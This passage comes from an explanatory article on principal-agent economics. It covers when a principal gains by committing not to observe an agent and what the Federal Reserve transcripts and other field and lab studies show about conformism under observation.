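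An honest principal may gain nothing from her honesty if the agent can't recognize it. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) studies principals who offer contracts and privately know how much they would lose by breaking them. A principal with a lot to lose would like to offer a contract that relies on her word, but one with little to lose would make the same offer. Under a standard restriction on what the agent may infer from an unexpected offer, every principal earns only what the least reliable one would earn if the agent knew how unreliable she was. The paper covers promises about how the principal will respond to the agent's action, but the same reasoning suggests that a principal who promises not to look needs a safeguard the agent can see.

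### Knowing why the agent failed

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, also showed that a principal may be worse off when information about an agent's performance becomes cheaper, because her threat to dismiss him if he fails becomes less credible. If she learns that an agent who failed is able but was unlucky, she will want to keep him.

For example, suppose half of all agents are able and half are ordinary, and no agent knows which he is. Effort raises an able agent's chance of success from 50% to 80%, and an ordinary agent's from 10% to 40%. Effort lowers the agent's payoff by 0.2, and keeping his job for a second and final year raises it by 1. No agent makes an effort in the final year. Each success is worth 1 to the principal.

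If the principal sees only the outcome, she puts the chance that the agent is able at 67% after a success and 25% after a failure. A replacement has a 50% chance of being able, so she keeps agents who succeed and dismisses those who fail. Effort makes an agent 30 percentage points more likely to keep his job, which matters more to him than avoiding the effort, so he works.

Now suppose the principal can investigate after seeing the outcome and find out whether the agent is able. She wants the best person for next year, so whatever the outcome, she would keep an able agent and replace an ordinary one. She would keep an able agent even if he had failed because he was lazy. Effort no longer affects whether the agent keeps his job, so he makes none.

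| Cost of an investigation | Does she investigate? | Success this year | Success next year | Her total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Never | 60% | 34% | 0.94 |
| 0.03 | Always | 30% | 40% | 0.67 |

Cheaper investigations improve sorting, but she loses much more from weaker discipline.

A written contract doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Suppose it requires the principal to dismiss any agent who fails. If she learns that an agent who failed is able, they both want him to stay, so they agree to cancel the clause. In Hermalin and Katz's model, renegotiation helps an owner who has seen the repairman's effort, because a lazy repairman would have to accept a worse offer. Here the principal learns the agent's ability, which he can't change by working harder.

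"Arm's length" describes dealings between parties who keep their distance, such as a company and an outside supplier. By Crémer's argument, the company may find it easier to drop a supplier for late deliveries than to dismiss one of its own managers, whose excuses it can check. Crémer (2009) later found, in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

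The principal can also reduce her own incentive to investigate. In the model in *Supporting and Assessing Agents*, a principal can help an agent do his job. This support makes his output a better guide to his ability, so she has less need to monitor him. She is then more likely to base her decision to keep him on his output, which gives him more reason to work. An organization should therefore offer more support than the direct return on that support would justify.

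### Overruling the agent

A principal who can overrule an agent may also discourage him from looking for good ideas. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). A chief executive may have the right to reject any project, but if she knows little about the projects, she will approve whatever her manager suggests, which gives him real authority.

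In their model, the manager finds out about the possible projects with probability $e$, which measures his initiative. The chief executive finds out about them herself with probability $E$. If she is informed, she chooses her own favourite. If only he is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth $b$ to him. If neither is informed, there is no project. Suppose his initiative costs him $e^2/2$. His research affects which project he gets only when she is uninformed, so he chooses

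$$e=(1-E)\,b$$

If $b$ is 0.8, the agent's initiative is 0.4 when the principal is informed half the time and 0.6 when she is informed a quarter of the time.

When the chief executive knows less, she loses control over which project goes ahead. Suppose her favourite project is worth 1 to her and her subordinate's favourite is worth 1/2 to her on average, while he values her favourite half as much as his own. Being informed with probability $E$ reduces her payoff by $0.8E^2$. The last column shows what happens if she gives him the right to decide, so that she can only suggest a project when he hasn't found one.

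| | She is informed half the time | She is informed a quarter of the time | He has the right to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| His initiative | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Her favourite goes ahead | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| His favourite goes ahead | 20% | 45% | 73% |
| No project | 30% | 30% | 22% |
| Her payoff before costs | 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.41 |
| Her payoff after costs | 0.40 | 0.425 | 0.39 |

When the principal is informed a quarter of the time instead of half, the agent's extra initiative keeps the number of projects the same, but he chooses more of them. This loss of control lowers her payoff by 0.125. Doing less research herself raises it by 0.15, so she is slightly better off overall.

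Being informed a quarter of the time is best for her, but she can't commit to that just by promising it. If he believed her and chose an initiative of 0.6, she would want to be informed 44% of the time. He expects this and does less research, which gives her even more reason to do her own. They end up with the outcome in the first column. Giving him the right to decide would be a stronger commitment, but here she would lose too much control.

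### Making it hard to look

Aghion and Tirole suggest that the chief executive can commit herself by supervising too many people. If she takes on a second manager with the same kind of job, and her costs depend on the total attention she gives the two managers, she will be informed about each one's projects only 21% of the time. Each manager's initiative rises to 0.63. Aghion and Tirole note that she would be better off spending the time on leisure than taking on so much work, but she can't commit herself to staying away. They show that the best firm in their model always has more subordinates than would be worthwhile if extra hiring didn't encourage initiative.

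Other circumstances have a similar effect. When several owners share a firm's profits, each may leave the investigating to the others. An urgent decision leaves the principal less time to investigate. A patient principal with many subordinates can also build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, even though she would like to overrule them on small ones too.

A chain of command, in which employees communicate only with their immediate superiors, can keep top management from learning too much about managers. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (Friebel and Raith, 2001) considers a weak manager who hires a worker. A good worker helps him succeed but may tell top management that she is better than he is and take his job. Suppose his project succeeds 60% of the time with a good worker and 40% of the time with a weak one, and he keeps his job if it succeeds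 and nobody exposes him. If a good worker's report reaches top management more than a third of the time, he is safer with a weak worker. Restricting such reports gives him a reason to hire well but makes him harder to replace. Friebel and Raith mention a 1997 survey in which only 9% of 305 firms had subordinates appraise their managers.

### Delays and summaries

A principal can also arrange to receive information only after a delay. The delay needed depends on what the agent fears. In the version of Prat's example where able managers are wrong in only a quarter of blue-chip years, the investor can safely see the portfolio together with the return, but not before it. In the original example, the manager still conforms if the investor sees them together, so she has to wait until she has decided whether to keep him, or longer if he worries about what later employers will think.

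Secrecy under the Swedish rule that Prat cites doesn't last that long. Under Sweden's current Freedom of the Press Act, a document that an authority draws up generally becomes available when the authority sends it out or settles the matter. Officials can therefore discuss a decision in private, but voters can learn about it long before they know how well it worked.

The 60-day delay in publishing US fund holdings does little to prevent conformism either. It makes a fund's trades harder for outsiders to copy, but an investor who reviews her manager at the end of the year can already see three of that year's four quarterly reports. The rule therefore suits the third-party rationale for secrecy better than the agency rationale.

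Reports can also give totals without details. Prat mentions companies that report their overall profit every quarter but break it down by line of business only once a year. Shareholders can then follow short-term results without seeing how managers divide resources between businesses. In 2023, the US Financial Accounting Standards Board issued a standard that extended the annual breakdown to interim reports, so shareholders now see more of how resources are divided during the year.

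Another of Prat's examples has changed. When he wrote, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers negotiate laws, met behind closed doors. Since 2009, the EU treaties have required it to meet in public when it debates and votes on legislation. Secrecy required by law is more reliable than a private promise because the principal can't end it at will, but legislators can still change the law.

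An outside rater could let a principal use some of the information without seeing all of it. For example, an independent firm could inspect a manager's portfolio and give the investor only a rating, calculated by a formula that everyone knows in advance. Yildirim's confidential ratings require this kind of commitment. However, once the manager had chosen the holdings, the investor would still be willing to pay for the full list. The arrangement works only if the rater would lose more by selling the list than the investor would pay for it.

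### When secrecy protects corruption

An agent may also use secrecy to steal. Prat acknowledges that the risk of conformism must be weighed against opportunities for abuse such as late trading, in which favoured investors buy fund shares after the market closes at the price set before it closed. His argument does not support hiding outcomes. He points out that most corporate scandals of the time involved distorted profits, which are an outcome.

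The balance depends partly on whether the principal knows in advance what misconduct looks like. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of borrowers, taxpayers and managers who might embezzle. In those cases, everyone knows which behaviour is wrong, and closer checks make people behave better. In their model, checks discourage initiative because the agent's job is to find out which project is best.

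A rough calculation shows how much theft would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. In Prat's original example, hiding the portfolio makes a good return 12.5 percentage points more likely. If a good year earns the fund 10% more than a bad year, secrecy is worth 1.25% of the fund each year. Suppose one manager in twenty would steal if nobody could see his portfolio. Secrecy is worthwhile only if such a manager would take less than a quarter of the fund. If one in four would steal, the limit is 5%. If managers would follow their research even when the investor saw their portfolios, she would gain nothing from secrecy, so any theft would be a reason to look.

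In the Indonesian road projects described earlier, the promise of an audit reduced missing spending by 8.5 percentage points. In Prat's example, secrecy would be worth that much only if a good year earned 68% more than a bad one. Building a village road also depends less on private forecasts than choosing a portfolio does, so there is less useful judgment for audits to distort.

The principal may be able to check for misconduct without seeing the manager's decisions herself. An auditor can examine every trade and tell her only whether the manager broke the law. This protects her from theft without showing her which shares he favoured, if the auditor can recognize theft without judging the investment. It works less well when the decision itself may be corrupt. If an official gives a contract to a friend's company, an auditor has to judge whether another company would have been better.

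Executive privilege allows US presidents to withhold information from Congress, the courts and the public. The voters are the principal, but the president, their agent, invokes the secrecy and may have something to hide. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court accepted that advisers may be less candid if they expect their words to become public, but it still ordered President Nixon to hand over tapes that prosecutors needed for a criminal trial. Under this approach, advisers can usually speak in confidence, but a general interest in candour doesn't protect specific evidence of a crime.

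## Do observed decision makers conform in practice?

Conformism is difficult to test because researchers rarely know what the agent knew. They also need a case in which observers began to see more for reasons unrelated to the agents' behavior. Such a change happened almost by accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

### The transcripts that members didn't know about

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of the regional reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 vote at each meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts still existed. According to the Kansas City Fed's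 *A Corollary of Accountability*, the transcripts covered 17 years, and their existence surprised many of the Fed's top officials. The Fed quickly agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for future meetings.

Outsiders could already see the committee's decisions and each member's vote. The transcripts also showed what each member had advised and why. Greenspan had told Congress he feared that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

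Formal votes are a poor guide to disagreement on the committee. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, studied meetings from 1989 to 1997 and found dissent in only 7.5% of formal votes. In the discussions, members who had a vote disagreed with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time, and members without one 19.3% of the time. (These are corrected figures. The original article gave 28% and 34%.)

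Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, therefore compared what members said before and after the discovery. Members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew that outsiders would read their words. The 2004 version of the paper reports this for opinions on both the current interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about future changes.

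Everyone on the committee learned about the transcripts at the same time, so this comparison can't rule out other explanations. Members may have disagreed less after 1993 because the economy had changed or because Greenspan had become more dominant.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more of a reputation left to build, so if reputation matters, publication should change their behaviour more. A recession or a new style of debate would affect everyone at the meeting, so it wouldn't explain a difference between the two groups.

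The study follows the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light, from four years before to four years after. Hansen and colleagues used a computer model that groups words that tend to occur together into 40 topics. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, Greenspan proposes a policy and the others react, which gives them something to conform to.

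The table shows how publication changed a newcomer's behaviour relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The changes are percentages of the average before publication.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Share of time on data | +24% | No clear change |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
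| Overlap with the committee's average topics | −1% to −7% | 0 to +6% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy. When discussing policy, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and were less likely to dissent. The first pattern fits the discipline effect, since outsiders can use a transcript to measure each member's work more precisely, and the second fits conformism.

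The evidence on dissent is weaker than the table suggests. Hansen and colleagues used the topics each member discussed to estimate his chance of dissenting. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of dissent instead, the difference between newcomers and veterans was in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. They also repeated the analysis as if publication had begun in October 1990. Hardly any differences were significant, but members cited more numbers when discussing the economy after that date too. This rise was about as large as the one after actual publication, though less certain, so some of the actual rise may have had nothing to do with the transcripts.

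Members may also have moved their disagreements out of the meeting. Greenspan used to visit the governors individually beforehand to explain which policy he was leaning towards. If these visits explained the results, the results should weaken when the governors are left out of the analysis, but they become stronger.

Hansen and colleagues measured influence to judge which effect was larger. A member counts as influential if others later talk about the topics he raised, especially if those others are influential themselves. After publication, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose 2% to 12% relative to veterans', depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that discipline, which made newcomers prepare better, outweighed newcomers' reluctance to disagree. They add that this doesn't prove monetary policy improved.

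Some of the measured influence could also come from conformism. A newcomer who guesses what Greenspan will want to talk about, and raises it first, looks influential even if he has told Greenspan nothing new.

Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing only the part of a meeting for which members prepare. At the Bank of England, members of the rate-setting committee debated freely on the first day and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, eight years after each meeting.

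### Less disagreement, better advice?

A fall in disagreement is harmful if members are withholding useful information, but they may instead be suppressing their biases. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) tries to separate these explanations using 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008.

Before the transcripts came to light, governors disagreed with the chairman's proposed rate 29% of the time. Afterwards, their rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points, while the presidents' fell by less than half as much. Presidents had usually wanted higher interest rates than governors did, and this gap narrowed too. But presidents also became more responsive to unemployment in their own regions, so they weren't simply all moving towards the same view.

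Iaryczower and colleagues then fitted a model in which some members are experts who always know the right policy, and the others want outsiders to think they are experts too. A member who leans towards low rates has to hide it if outsiders will read his advice, because an expert would recommend low rates only when the economy needed them. The estimates suggest that hiding such leanings improved members' advice more than their concern for reputation harmed it in other ways. Publication made the right recommendation more likely overall and in recessions, but less likely in booms. Similarly, disloyal governors in Maskin and Tirole's model serve voters better because they want to look loyal.

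No one can check these recommendations against a known correct policy, so the model estimates the correct policy from the pattern of members' recommendations. It also simplifies every meeting to a choice between a higher and a lower rate.

The two studies also disagree about whether presidents or governors care more about reputation. Hansen and colleagues suspect that presidents do, because their results are stronger when governors are excluded, while Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that the typical governor cares more. Iaryczower and colleagues also doubt that effort is the main issue on this committee, because large staffs prepare material for its members. If they are right, a newcomer who cites more numbers isn't necessarily working harder.

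### Vietnamese legislators online

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012), by Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran, reports an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly. Delegates there can question ministers in public sessions, but the Communist Party controls who may stand for election. The researchers arranged for an online newspaper to publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, describing what they did in the assembly. The other delegates were the comparison group.

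On average, the profiles made no clear difference to how delegates behaved. But in provinces where many people used the internet, delegates with profiles participated less in the question sessions than those without, and were less likely to be re-elected.

The researchers chose the delegates at random, so a changing economy doesn't bias the comparison. But the main result depends on dividing the provinces by internet use, which the researchers couldn't assign at random. Provinces with many internet users are also richer and more urban, so something other than internet use may have made publicity riskier for delegates there.

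### Publishing votes or only the decision

Committees like the Fed's, unlike single agents, raise the question of whether to publish individual votes or only the group's decision. Suppose a committee has two members and makes a change only if both vote for it. Each member has a 25% chance of being able, in which case he always knows whether the change is right. Otherwise he is right 55% of the time. Each votes for what he thinks is right, and the committee rejects a change that it should have made. If outsiders see only the decision, they put each member's chance of being able at 15%. If they see the votes, they put it at 38% for a member who voted for the change and at zero for one who voted against it.

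Gilat Levy compared secret and published votes in a 2007 paper on committees whose members know their own ability but can't talk to each other. She found that keeping votes secret favours the status quo. Publishing them makes members more willing to vote against expectations, because a member who turns out to be right gets individual credit.

Members of real committees talk to each other, and what they say may depend on who is listening. Fehrler and Hughes (2016) tested this in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, with 132 students in a Zurich laboratory. In each of 20 rounds, two voters had to decide whether a jar was blue or red, with both colours equally likely. On average, one voter in four learned the colour for certain. The others saw one ball from the jar, in which 11 of the 20 balls matched the jar's colour. Voters knew how good their own information was, but not how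 good their partner's was.

The voters each announced a colour, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The group chose red only if both voted for it. A third student, the observer, played the principal. She learned the jar's true colour and then estimated how likely a voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay depended only on this estimate. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong colour.

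| What the observer saw before judging | Errors when blue was right | Errors when red was right | All errors | Errors predicted by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% | 25.3% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% | 33.8% |

When the observer saw only the decision, she had to judge both voters alike, so they had every reason to help each other. Hardly anyone lied, and a poorly informed voter always deferred to a partner who said he knew the colour.

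When the observer could see everything, poorly informed voters tried to look well informed. Of the voters who said they knew the colour, 51% were lying. A poorly informed voter changed his mind only about 47% of the time when his partner claimed to know better, since doing so would show that he hadn't known the answer. Groups therefore often failed to agree on red when red was right. The theory predicted that nobody would change his mind, but some students seem to have disliked lying, and observers didn't punish a change of mind as severely as they should have.

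When votes were published, well-informed voters named the wrong colour to their partners 19% of the time. Their own votes were nearly always right, so they may have hoped to stand out from partners who voted wrongly. This was the surprising result, because publishing the votes should in theory have made no difference. Voters could have pooled their information privately and then voted together. The result suggests that keeping the discussion private isn't enough to make committee members share what they know.

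The evidence is much stronger for each colour separately than for the overall difference. Errors were significantly more common when red was right, and significantly less common when blue was right, if observers saw everything rather than only the decision. The overall difference is 6.3 percentage points, but its standard error is about 4.7 points, so it could be due to chance. Which arrangement is better also depends on how much each error harms the principal. At these error rates, she would prefer to see everything if wrongly making a change harmed her more than twice as much as wrongly rejecting one.

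In this experiment, voters who wanted to look able refused to agree with each other, while the Fed's newcomers became less likely to disagree. The difference may be because the voters knew how good their information was. In theory, agents who don't know their own ability tend to conform to what others expect, while those who do know may exaggerate their differences.

Observation can also lead agents to imitate behaviour that helps the principal. *An offer you can refuse* (Kartal and Tremewan, 2016) reports an experiment in which advisers could take a payment from a third party in return for recommending the policy it preferred. More advisers refused the payment when the person they advised could see whether they had taken it, and the resulting decisions were more accurate. But the benefit faded during the experiment, as advisers learned that most people still trusted those who took the payment.

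### Pension funds and mutual funds

Prat's evidence comes from fund managers. In *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry* (1992), Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny found that shares held by US pension funds earned lower returns than those held by mutual funds. This was puzzling because professionals with a lot of money at stake monitor pension funds, while the many small investors in a mutual fund have little reason to monitor it.

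Prat suggests that the monitoring itself may be the cause. Pension plan sponsors see a manager's returns and also hear about his strategy, which would give managers more reason to conform.

Lakonishok and his coauthors had already proposed that close monitoring creates an agency problem, but in their account the monitors are agents too. The staff who choose a pension fund's managers act for the company, and they may prefer a manager whose strategy is easy to defend to their superiors, even if another would earn more. The two kinds of fund may also have taken different risks or attracted different managers.

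Prat's explanation also requires that managers ignore research that would have helped them pick shares. If research hardly helps, as many studies of fund returns suggest, conformism would cost investors very little, and something else would have to explain most of the gap.

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), which Hansen and colleagues cite, offers more direct evidence of conformism in finance. Stock analysts with less than three years' experience made earnings forecasts closer to the consensus than more experienced analysts did. This fits the theory, although new analysts might also rely on the consensus because they know less.

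A change in disclosure rules would be a better test of Prat's explanation than a comparison of two kinds of fund. In May 2004, the SEC began to require US mutual funds to publish their holdings every quarter instead of every six months. Vikas Agarwal, Kevin Mullally, Yuehua Tang and Baozhong Yang found in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* (2015) that performance fell more at funds with better information, especially those that held shares outsiders knew little about.

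Conformism could have this effect, since the managers with the best information have the most to lose by ignoring it. But the shares these funds held also became easier to trade, which suggests that the published holdings revealed what the managers knew. The fall in performance therefore supports the third-party rationale for secrecy at least as well as it supports Prat's.

### Is reputation the reason?

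An agent may change his behaviour under observation for reasons other than wanting to look able. The studies differ in how well they rule out these other reasons.

| Evidence | Why reputation might not be the reason |
|---|---|
| Meade and Stasavage | Members may have wanted to present a united front to protect the Fed |
| Hansen and colleagues | Newcomers may have had other reasons to react more strongly, such as being less used to public attention |
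| Iaryczower and colleagues | The estimates assume that members' other aims stayed the same after 1993 |
| Vietnamese experiment | Delegates may have feared punishment by the party |
| Fehrler and Hughes | Some voters disliked lying, but this made them more honest |
| Pension and mutual funds | The funds differed in many ways besides how closely clients watched them |

Only the Zurich experiment made reputation the agents' sole source of pay, and it is the clearest evidence that the wish to look able can stop people from using good information. Its voters were students guessing the colour of a jar, so we can't infer from it how strong this wish is among central bankers. Hansen and colleagues provide the best evidence from a real institution, because their method removes the effects of anything that influenced all members equally.

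The field studies support the prediction that observed agents become more reluctant to disagree in public, but they don't show that this usually leaves the principal worse off. Both Fed studies that tried to weigh the good effects of observation against the bad found that the good effects were larger.

None of these studies tests Prat's prediction that seeing outcomes makes it safer to see decisions. Because of the Fed's five-year delay, outsiders usually know how the economy turned out before they read what members advised. In Zurich, the observer always learned the colour of the jar. A future experiment could withhold the colour from some observers and check whether the voters they watch become even less willing to change their minds.
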